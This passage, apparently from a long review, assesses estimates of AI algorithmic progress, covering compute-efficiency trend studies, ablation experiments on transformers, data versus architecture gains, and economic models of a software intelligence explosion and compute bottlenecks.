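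The deadline has passed, but no published result has been found for either forecast. Checking them would require a reliable compute estimate for the qualifying model that used the least compute, and a score on the 2025 version of the index. Scher expected Artificial Analysis to change its mix of tests over time, and after such a change a score of 65 would no longer represent the same ability. Until someone checks the forecasts, they are not evidence for either a high or a low rate.

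### Missing figures and absurd results

Developers often keep their training compute secret, so analysts have to estimate it. Errors especially distort trend lines drawn through the models that used the least compute, because a model whose compute is underestimated is likely to appear to set a record. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates of around 200× a year, before Scher found wrong figures for a couple of models in Epoch AI's database.

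Missing models also distort the lines. OpenAI's o1 would probably have been the first model at the level of xAI's Grok 3, and it plausibly took less compute, but it has no good compute estimate. The line at that level therefore starts with Grok 3 and falls too steeply. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week after Grok 3 with far less compute. The gap arose because xAI had used a lot of compute, not because a year's worth of algorithmic progress had happened in a week.

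The *Rosetta Stone* paper gives an even stranger case. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, a fivefold improvement in one month is a rate of 5¹², or about 244 million×, a year. When Scher included Grok 4, whose compute estimate is less certain, the estimate for one capability level was more than 10¹⁶× a year.

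The critic argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B accounted for Scher's whole result, since their developers had made up for inefficient methods with extra compute. Scher reran the analysis without them. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. The critic withdrew the claim, but still thought this was a large change for two models to cause, and argued that a method whose estimates range from near 1× to many thousands is unreliable. Scher agreed that nobody should trust the exact number, but replied that even the low estimates were mostly above 3×. In the main analysis, only one of twelve capability levels gave an estimate below 3×, and that estimate was based on just two models.

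That reply is a successful argument against a rate of 3× for catch-up progress, and the critic accepted this. But it doesn't justify the 60× figure. Compute estimates that are too low and wasteful first models both make the lines steeper, so these errors don't cancel out.

Statistical models produce fewer absurd results because they use more of the data. But compute and algorithms improved together, so the effect of one can easily be mistaken for the effect of the other in a fitted equation, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Their trend implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2014 and 2023, yet no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. This is unsurprising because early researchers had no reason to train their models on enormous amounts of compute, but it means that the total is an extrapolation.

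### Distillation, tuned benchmarks and uncounted compute

Distillation makes measured progress look faster than it is, because the usual records leave out the compute of the larger model that the distilled model learned from. *Rosetta Stone* removed distilled models from its main analysis, while Scher kept them because followers can learn from existing models. Keeping them makes sense for measuring catch-up progress, and removing them makes sense for measuring progress at the frontier. The choice made little difference in the *Rosetta Stone* data, where the rate was 6× without distilled models and 5× with them.

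However, outsiders often can't tell which models belong in the group. OpenAI may have distilled even o3, a leading model in its day, partly from GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's models use compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's only 2.3 times as efficiently. Microsoft trained its Phi models heavily on text written by other models, so part of its advantage may come from compute that other developers used.

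Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which raises scores without an equal gain in useful ability. In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing two groups of benchmarks, those on which a leading company had published its own results and those on which none had. Models did better on the first group by 0.12 units of capability, which is less than three months of progress at the frontier and could have arisen by chance.

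The small difference could still matter for the rate, because 0.12 units of capability correspond to a factor of two in compute at the paper's central value of k. If the whole difference had built up within one year, that year's true gain would have been 3× instead of 6×, though it probably built up more slowly. But the test would miss any tuning that raised scores on both groups, and it is too weak to rule out a moderate exaggeration.

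The records also tend to count only the compute used in pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. They leave out post-training, which is all later training, including the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Scher thought that post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of models in the data, with Grok 4 as an exception. That assumption is becoming less safe. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. As more compute goes into post-training, leaving it out makes new models look more efficient than they are.

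Reasoning models also shift some of the computation from training to use. Scher checked the trend against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with about one-eleventh of the training compute, equivalent to a reduction of nearly 50× a year. But the newer model wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, against 8.5 million for the older one, and Scher estimated that this cost $38 instead of $3.40, about eleven times as much. Scher thinks the higher running cost matters little because an AI task still costs little in absolute terms. The critic disagreed because running costs are substantial for the hardest tasks that people now pay AI to do.

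The 2024 estimate has the opposite fault, since Ho and colleagues left out gains from post-training. Anthropic has informally put those at 3× a year, without giving its reasoning. If they multiply with the 3× from pre-training, the total is 9×, close to the 10× in the Epoch AI essay, though the post-training factor is little more than a guess. The essay's figure is meant to cover all training compute, which is probably the best argument for preferring it to 3×.

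### Whitfill's objection

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identified a problem with Ho and colleagues' equation that more data of the same kind would not solve. The equation treats all models from the same date as equally advanced, but some developers have better methods than others, and the quality of a developer's methods may affect how much compute it uses.

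If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, those models do well because of both their methods and their size. The equation includes only size, so it attributes the whole advantage to compute. This overstates the effect of compute and leaves too little improvement to attribute to algorithms, so the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too low. If the best methods instead belong to developers with little compute, who have the most reason to use it efficiently, the estimated rate is too high.

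In a simulation, Whitfill found that this could distort the rate by up to a factor of four in either direction. *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill's summary of the note, adds that experimental results give "weak evidence" that the 2024 estimate was nine times too high. The factor of nine must apply to the exponential growth rate, since dividing 3× a year by nine would mean that algorithms were getting worse. The compute needed for a given level of performance would then halve every six years instead of every eight months, an efficiency gain of about 12% a year. At that pace, ordinary algorithmic progress would hardly matter to a forecast of AGI in the next few years.

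The Epoch AI essay calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal", but still favours a rate of several times a year, partly because of a comparison between two OpenAI models. The 2025 model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Going by how fast scores rose with compute among earlier GPT models, the improvement implies algorithmic progress of 2–5× a year. Distillation may have helped gpt-oss-20b, but it would have to account for nearly all of the gain to bring the rate down to 12% a year.

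Two of the later studies also avoid part of the problem. *Rosetta Stone* measured the effect of compute within families of models that share the same methods, so differences between developers could not distort it, but the measurement relied on only twelve Llama models. Mertens and colleagues gave each major developer its own term and still found about 3.5× a year. Their approach doesn't remove the bias completely, because a single company's models also differ greatly in efficiency, and its best methods may go into its largest or its smallest models.

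Whitfill's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust the 2024 paper's interval, but only weak evidence that progress is as slow as 12% a year. Whitfill's own later estimate, with Snodin and Becker, was about 3×.

### Has progress sped up?

Published estimates of algorithmic progress rose from 1.7× a year in 2020 to 2.5× in 2022 and 3× in 2024, and those from 2025 range from 3× to 60×. The higher 2025 figures may not reflect acceleration, because the measure changed almost every time. The 2020 and 2022 figures are for image recognition, while the 2024 figure is for predicting text and leaves out post-training. Most of the 2025 figures use benchmark scores, include some gains from post-training, and in some cases follow only the cheapest models.

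Comparisons that keep the method roughly constant show much less change. Mertens and colleagues' estimate of 3.5× for 2023 and 2024 is close to Ho and colleagues' 3× for 2012 to 2023, and both describe typical models. When Scher used only models from July 2024 onwards, the median rate was 17× instead of 16×. Ho and colleagues looked for a change within their period by estimating separate rates before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. The later rate was always higher, but the difference was clear only when they split the data at 2017. They had too few models to detect a small change.

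The best evidence of a real acceleration comes from the *Rosetta Stone* paper. The capability of the leading models rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. Part of that rise comes from compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of the largest training runs at about 5× a year, which would add 0.27 units a year at the paper's central value of k. If compute grew at that rate throughout, algorithmic progress must have risen from about 1.6× a year before April 2024 to about 12× a year afterwards.

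That calculation overstates how certain the change is. In simulated data with no acceleration, the same procedure falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and the change in the real data fell just short of the researchers' threshold for detecting one. The jump from 1.6× to 12× also depends on a value of k taken from twelve models.

If the acceleration was real, reasoning models probably caused much of it, since every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. In that case, a single discovery would have opened up a run of easy gains. The rate could fall again before AGI arrives, so 12× is a poor basis for extrapolation.

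For the leading systems, a range of about 3× to 10× a year fits this record better than 60×. The low end comes from methods that follow typical models, and the high end makes a rough allowance for post-training. Even 3× would be fast for most technologies, but only the upper part of the range approaches what many forecasters mean by "extremely fast". The datasets behind these estimates all end in 2025 or earlier, so they can show little of AI's effect on AI research, which companies were reporting in 2026, according to Tadepalli.

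## Experiments on where past efficiency gains came from

In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho guesses that algorithms improve about 10× a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should use compute about a million times as efficiently as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds that hard to believe, because the two models have much the same basic design. Comparing released models can't establish where such a gain came from, since each differs from its predecessors in many ways at once. Experimenters can change one thing at a time, but so far they have mostly done so with very small models.

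### Swapping the parts of a small transformer

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had inferred for 2012 to 2023. They ran tests called ablations on a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing a newer component with an older one and measuring how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. They tried several learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters, for each version so that a bad setting wouldn't make an older component look worse than it was.

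| Component | Older version | Newer version | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser (the rule for updating parameters) | SGD | AdamW | 1.87× |
| Place of the normalisation step, which keeps numbers in a stable range | After each block | Before each block | 1.87× |
| Encoding of word order | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44× |
| Activation function (a simple operation inside each layer) | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
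| Type of normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Schedule for changing the learning rate | Several | Several | Under 1.05× |

These gains overlap. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "Retro Transformer", close to the original 2017 design, by reverting four components at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.43 times as efficient as the Retro Transformer, but it was only 1.33 times. They compare reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

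The biggest design change of the period was the switch from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) to transformers. An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a transformer has direct access to all the earlier tokens. In the smallest comparison, the modern transformer was 6.28 times as efficient as an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues later revised this figure to 7.9.

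They then included published estimates for changes they hadn't tested. These were about 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only part of the network, 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 3× for better datasets. The combined gain was about 60×, which left a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

### A gap that widens with compute

A small experiment can understate the efficiency gain a large developer would get. On a graph of capability against training compute, the efficiency gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers is the horizontal gap between their lines. If the transformer line is steeper, the gap widens as compute increases.

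Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes and found that the transformer line was steeper. The efficiency gain rose from 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The lines for the modern and Retro transformers were nearly parallel, so the post-2017 changes in that comparison gave about the same small gain at every size tested.

Another scale-dependent improvement came from correcting mistaken advice about how to spend training compute. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more training data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, a rule now named after their model, Chinchilla. The old advice wasted little compute at the sizes Kaplan had tested, but more and more as training runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculated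 this gain without training any models.

They then extended the lines to two much larger amounts of compute, which stand for the frontier in 2023 and 2025.

| Source of the gain | At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP (2023) | At 2 × 10²³ FLOP (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 725× | 846× |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | Nearly 10× |
| Everything else counted | 2.6× | About 2.5× |
| Total | 6,930× | 21,400× |

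The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rule account for 91% of the 2025 total, measured in orders of magnitude. The 2023 total equals 2.23× a year since 2012, compared with the 2.83× a year that Gundlach and colleagues derive from Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time. Better data, better tokenisation or many small untested improvements could explain the remaining threefold difference.

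The "frontier" in these calculations is a trend line through notable models. Its 2025 value is slightly below the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, so the same method would give a larger total for the biggest models of 2025.

### Six orders of magnitude beyond the data

The transformer experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTM experiments below 10¹⁷. To get the 2025 total, Gundlach and colleagues therefore had to extend the transformer line by more than five orders of magnitude and the LSTM line by more than six.

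A small error in slope changes the result a lot over that distance. Between the two measured points, the transformer's advantage grew about 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, it would grow from 26× to roughly 18,000× at 2 × 10²³ FLOP. If it only doubled with each tenfold increase, it would reach about 3,000×.

The measured slope could also be wrong. Researchers spent years learning how to train transformers well, but few have studied how to scale LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues say better settings might narrow the gap. Changing one setting lowered their own LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Earlier evidence on slopes is mixed. A 2021 study of speech models found that transformers had a steeper slope than LSTMs, while a 2022 study of translation found little difference among several designs, including a hybrid of the two.

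The extrapolation roughly agrees with other estimates nearer the measured range. It puts the transformer's advantage at 91× for the largest models of 2017, compared with 60× from Ho and colleagues and 20–50× from another team. So there is decent evidence that this advantage grows with scale, but the 21,400× total is little more than an illustration.

### Progress compared with what?

A steeper line also makes the rate of progress depend on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a company keeps training larger mixture-of-experts transformers and changes nothing else, its efficiency gain grows by 63% a year compared with LSTMs but stays at 2× compared with ordinary transformers. Both calculations are correct, but a forecast that starts from today's methods needs the second, which shows no algorithmic progress.

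Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* shows that if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP instead of growing, the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 would have been 155× instead of 21,400×, or 1.9× a year instead of 3.5×. Nearly all of that 155× comes from the switch to transformers. Without the switch, the gain over the eight years would have been about 25×, or 1.5× a year, even at the larger scale.

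These low rates leave out some progress. Forethought cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models that found gains of 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, well above the 2× that Gundlach and colleagues include in their total. The studies' estimates differ, but in both the gain grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues also leave out everything after pre-training.

### Which ideas need a lot of compute?

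*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes an earlier study in which a University of Chicago team followed the GPT, BERT, Llama and DeepSeek models through successive versions and sorted the changes into two classes. A change was compute-independent if it helped small models and continued to help, or helped more, as models grew. It was compute-dependent if it did little for small models, or harmed them, and helped only with a lot of compute.

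Multi-query attention, a way of saving memory, is an example of a compute-dependent advance. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory wasn't scarce, so it seemed to have little value. It became important once models grew.

The team also tested several changes on a scaled-down GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent changes together gave a gain of about 3.5×. One was FlashAttention, which runs the same calculations faster but, according to Gundlach and colleagues, doesn't reduce the number of operations. Published estimates of the transformer's gain at large scale were 10–50×. Josephson suggests compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

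That figure is doubtful. The team relied partly on the literature to classify the advances and didn't train models at several scales. They may also have misclassified the transformer, which provides most of the compute-dependent gain. Gundlach and colleagues found that it was already six times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, a very small amount of compute, and that its advantage grew as compute increased. That makes the transformer compute-independent by Josephson's definition.

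The classification matters because a company short of compute can still find an idea that helps small models, even if it can't yet get the full benefit. An idea that fails in small tests but helps large models is much harder for it to find. Good results in small tests can also mislead. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many changes look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale.

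### The case that better data did most of the work

Scale dependence can't explain why newer transformers, such as gpt-oss-20b, do better than older ones trained with the same compute, such as GPT-3. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most such gains come from training data.

Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on a larger dataset that included a lot of synthetic text (text written by other models) on mathematics, programming and exam-style questions. Microsoft got similar gains from synthetic data with its Phi models.

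Developers also spend heavily on data. Millidge puts the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, at around $1 billion each. Ho says OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including simulated workplaces and websites where models practise tasks.

Distillation, as with DistilBERT, is an extreme case of using data to reduce the compute needed, and synthetic data from a stronger model can have a similar effect. But Ho isn't sure this explains enough of the efficiency gains, since some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress.

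Millidge admits that the argument rests more on experience in the field than on detailed evidence. Efficiency gains on tested subjects may also be larger than the gains in general ability, because developers choose data to suit the tasks they measure. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, though few people care about such posts.

Millidge proposed settling the question by training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute. Dwarkesh Patel and Han published a small version of this test in September 2026 as *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. Patel and Han trained models using different combinations of recipe and dataset, with 10¹⁷ to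 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

At the largest scale, six years of better data raised efficiency 12-fold, and six years of better model recipes raised it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han describe the two as mostly independent, because the sum of a data effect and a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. The compute savings overlap a lot, though. Independent gains would multiply to 44-fold, but the newest recipe with the newest data was only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest recipe with the oldest data, a gain of 1.57× a year.

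So data mattered more in this experiment, but Patel and Han give several reasons the balance may differ at the frontier. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one may learn more from a bigger, messier collection. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering helped at small scale but hurt once there was enough compute. Many changes to model design also help only in large runs, where they keep training stable or make it possible. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data or data written by experts, which are central to Millidge's argument.

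Patel and Han's result is easy to reconcile with that of Gundlach and colleagues, because the two experiments had different setups. Patel and Han varied the data and started from a transformer, while Gundlach and colleagues held the data fixed and started from LSTMs. In both experiments, changes to the transformer itself since about 2018 gave only a few-fold gain at small scale.

### What counts as algorithmic progress?

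In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes distinguishes better data from changes to the learning method, such as a new architecture or optimiser. Byrnes guesses that, apart from the transformer and the settings it needs, changes to the learning method have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. This guess draws heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, so it is not independent support for their results.

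Byrnes also puts methods for handling long texts in a separate category, probably an important one, but has no figure for them. Gundlach and colleagues trained their models on sequences of only 128 tokens, so they could hardly have measured the effect of these methods.

Another category is engineering that makes a particular model run faster on particular chips. FlashAttention alone made some training set-ups three times as fast. Byrnes argues that such gains can't continue exponentially, because no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time.

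Gains from this kind of engineering are also easy to count twice. Suppose a company's chips do useful calculations at 60% of their maximum speed. The company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure falls to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. If the company calls this a 1.5-fold algorithmic improvement and also counts the new chips at full value, it has counted the same gain twice. Byrnes suspects that Dario Amodei's estimate of 4× a year includes some double counting, but concedes that Amodei knows far more about training language models.

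Amodei has also written that leading companies regularly find improvements of around 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. The Retro Transformer is a reason not to multiply these figures together. Ten improvements of 1.2× would make a model about six times as efficient only if they didn't overlap.

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes divides this 600-fold saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning methods, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from data. These factors are guesses that fit the total, so they aren't independent evidence of where the saving came from. But if the hardware figure is right, the other three factors together made training about 100 times cheaper in seven years, or 1.9× a year.

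Byrnes goes further and says the eight-month halving time estimated by Ho and colleagues is mostly an artefact of their method, which counts the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM as algorithmic progress. That may be too strong, because their data include many models from after 2018, trained at different dates with different amounts of compute. If the later models had been no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fitted equation should have shown little progress in those years.

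### Gains after pre-training

Byrnes doesn't think the changes in the final category, such as reasoning and the ability to handle images, can be measured as efficiency gains. But a model that has learned to reason can match a larger one that hasn't, so we can ask how much extra compute would have given the same improvement as the reasoning training.

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg used the relationship between pre-training compute and benchmark scores to estimate how much more compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On graduate-level science questions and two sets of mathematics problems, the improvement from early reasoning models was equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase in pre-training compute. All three tests have definite answers, which suits reasoning models, and the estimate ignores the extra cost of running them.

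Other post-training techniques can produce gains as large. The Epoch AI essay cites rough estimates from 2023, which are usually between 5× and 30× for a single technique. Estimating the gain from combining techniques requires testing them together, not just multiplying their individual gains, because two techniques may fix the same weakness.

If these figures are even roughly right, post-training could explain why recent progress looks so much faster than the experiments on pre-training suggest. A single tenfold gain multiplies progress by 10 in the year it arrives, or by about 2.2 a year if it is spread over three years. After that, another discovery is needed to keep up the pace.

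The gains from post-training may also depend on scale. Reinforcement learning needs a model that succeeds at least occasionally, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. Ho thinks reasoning training would probably have done little for GPT-2. Forethought considers strong scale dependence likely, but found no experiment that measures how the gain changes with compute.

### What happens when compute stops growing

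If much of the past gain came from scaling up a few good ideas, progress can look very fast while compute grows and then slow down when compute stops growing. In the comparison at 10¹⁸ FLOP, holding compute fixed removes about half of the orders of magnitude of measured progress.

This is a bigger problem for a software-only singularity than for fast progress before AGI. Companies will probably keep enlarging their training runs until AGI arrives, so they can keep getting the gains that grow with scale. In a software-only singularity, computing power is fixed, so AI researchers would have to find new ideas to make up for those gains.

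Forecasts of fast progress before AGI still need some correction. Today's methods already include the transformer's steeper line, so a forecaster who uses that line to project the gains from growing compute and then adds the historical 3× a year for algorithms counts some of the gain twice. If a chip shortage slows the growth of training runs, measured algorithmic progress should slow too.

Progress through better data may depend less on growing compute. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's comment that automated researchers could make many of the past improvements to pre-training data by trying different datasets and seeing which worked. But filtering the same web pages more cleverly must eventually stop helping. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it.

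Scale dependence might even help a software-only singularity that starts late. Forethought points out that larger training runs could open up kinds of improvement that nobody can find today. If AI takes over research after compute has grown enormously, many of those improvements might still be undiscovered, though we can't tell how many from the past rate of progress.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale dependence weakens the case for an explosion but thinks the effect is small. Growth in compute between the discovery of an algorithm and the measurement of its benefit makes algorithmic progress look faster than it was. That growth is enormous over a decade, but Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time.

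Davidson illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3×. To remove the effect of scale, it should instead train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5×.

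Researchers often estimate r, the returns to software research, by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. The modest correction from 3.3× to 2.5× would lower r by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.2, which implies accelerating progress, would become 0.9, which implies slowing progress. These numbers are invented, so they don't measure the real correction, and Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data needed to calculate it.

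Davidson's argument is reasonable for companies' internal figures, if they do measure progress that way, but it doesn't apply to estimates that span a decade, such as the 22,000-fold gain. Frequent measurement also corrects only for how much a new algorithm helps at a given scale. Researchers may have found the algorithm only because they could test it in larger runs than the year before, and the measurements wouldn't show how many such discoveries they would miss if compute stopped growing.

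## Economic models of a speed-up that does not sustain itself

To forecast how fast progress will be after AI takes over research, a forecaster needs to know the value of r, how much research AI adds, and how quickly the resulting burst of progress fades. The models that economists use to estimate r can also be used to estimate the other two, but only with inputs that are largely guesswork.

### The growth law

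Most of these models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in whole economies. For AI software, it takes this form:

growth rate of S = δ × R^λ × S^(−β)

S is software efficiency. R is research input, the amount of work that human and AI researchers do. The constant δ only sets the units.

The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, if λ is 0.6. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.8, a tenfold gain in software efficiency slows the same team to 10^(−0.8), or about 16%, of its earlier pace.

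While people do the research, companies can keep progress steady by hiring. The growth of R then just offsets the rising difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of S. This means r = λ/β equals the growth rate of S divided by the growth rate of R, so analysts can estimate r from historical growth rates without knowing λ or β.

Once AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to S, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β). If r is below 1, β is larger than λ, so the exponent is negative and the growth rate falls as the software improves.

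If automation multiplies research input by some factor, the pace of progress initially rises by that factor to the power λ, whatever the value of β.

How long the burst lasts depends on λ as well as r. Each doubling of software takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. Forethought's case with an r of 0.7 ignored duplication, so each doubling took about 35% longer than the last. With the same r and a λ of 0.6, each would take 20% longer. For a given r, duplication therefore makes the pace fall more slowly, although it also makes the jump smaller.

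Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines r differently, as 1 + λ − β. The dividing line is still 1, but its values of r are not comparable with those in other papers.

### A worked example

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, so r is 0.75. Before automation, algorithms improve by one OOM a year. Automation then multiplies research input by 30, after which research input grows in proportion to S. These illustrative numbers don't come from any estimate.

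The pace jumps to 30^0.6, or about 7.7 OOMs a year. Each OOM gained then multiplies the pace by 10^(0.6 − 0.8), or 0.63.

| OOMs gained since automation | Pace at that point, in OOMs a year | Time to gain the next OOM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7 | 2 months |
| 1 | 4.9 | 3 months |
| 2 | 3.1 | 5 months |
| 3 | 1.9 | 8 months |

The first three OOMs take about ten months in total. Progress slows throughout, and after nearly two years the pace is back to one OOM a year. Software has gained about 4.4 OOMs by then. The first year alone brings more than three years' worth of progress at the one-OOM-a-year pace.

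The old pace in this example, 10× a year, is hard to reconcile with how fast research inputs have grown. If r is 0.75, that pace would have required research input to grow about 21-fold every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips 3.3-fold. An old pace of 3× a year would require input to grow about 4.3-fold, which is much closer to those estimates. If only the old pace changed, progress would start at 3.7 OOMs a year, and three OOMs would take 21 months. The first year would still bring a gain of about 140×.

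Feedback matters a great deal even in this example, where it is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose research input rose 30-fold and then stayed there because the AI researchers never benefited from better software. At the original pace, the first OOM would take four and a half months, but all three would take almost 18 years. A one-time increase in research without feedback would thus produce a short burst, and most of the progress after the first OOM depends on AI researchers benefiting from their own discoveries.

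That benefit takes time to arrive. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time taken by one trip around the loop the generation time, and shows that growth can't become infinite in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. The delay matters for slower growth too. In the worked example, software gains its first OOM in two months, and training a new model can take longer than that. The AI researchers would spend part of the burst running on old software, so real progress would probably fall between the two versions.

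### Adding experiments

The example also assumes that research requires only labor. In practice, researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests take chips. Economists often describe production from two inputs with a constant-elasticity formula, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, applies to AI research:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

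Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is labor, all measured relative to today. The two coefficients of ½ give the inputs equal weight, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, known as the Cobb–Douglas form, and enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labor grows, so with compute fixed at today's level, Y can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ).

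For example, with a ρ of −0.2 and 30 times as much labor, L^ρ is about 0.51. Its average with 1, the value for compute, is 0.753, and raising that to the power −5 gives a pace about 4.1 times today's. With unlimited labor, the pace is at most (½)^(−5), or 32 times today's.

| Labor multiplied by | Pace if ρ = 0 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.5× | 4.1× | 3.2× |
| 900 | 30× | 10× | 4.8× |
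| 100,000 | 316× | 20× | 5.5× |
| No limit | No limit | 32× | 5.7× |

People who disagree about ρ can therefore roughly agree on the effect of 30 times as much labor, but their forecasts diverge more as labor grows beyond that.

### How tight is the limit?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for a tight limit in a post for Epoch AI. They said they knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, but that inputs are often hard to substitute for one another elsewhere in the economy. They cited Oberfield and Raval's 2014 study of American manufacturing, whose result corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. With that value, they concluded, a software-only singularity would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson was unsure how they had reached that figure, but reconstructed the argument from the low ceiling on the speed of progress. If progress can never go more than six times as fast as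 today, it can't accelerate for long, and it must slow down as ideas get harder to find.

Davidson's first group of replies is about the evidence from factories. In these studies, the ratio of labor to capital typically varies by only a factor of about two, while automation could change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also count additional workers, not smarter or faster ones. The median guess of eight AI researchers surveyed for another project was that progress would be six times as fast if all their colleagues were as good as the best one. Estimates over longer periods put ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to use whichever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

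These are good reasons to distrust a ceiling of six, but they leave ρ unknown. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the most direct attempt to measure ρ in AI research, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, was inconclusive.

Davidson also argues that a ceiling below ten is implausible, and that even one below thirty seems too low, because a company with unlimited talent could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early, choose better ideas and optimise every part of its software. This is a judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, about a situation nobody has seen, so it gives a sceptic little reason to change their mind. Davidson adds that it would be enough for one route to better AI to avoid the bottleneck, such as generating better data or building better tools around an existing model. That is a fair objection to using a single ρ for all research,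 though each of those routes may also run out of easy gains.
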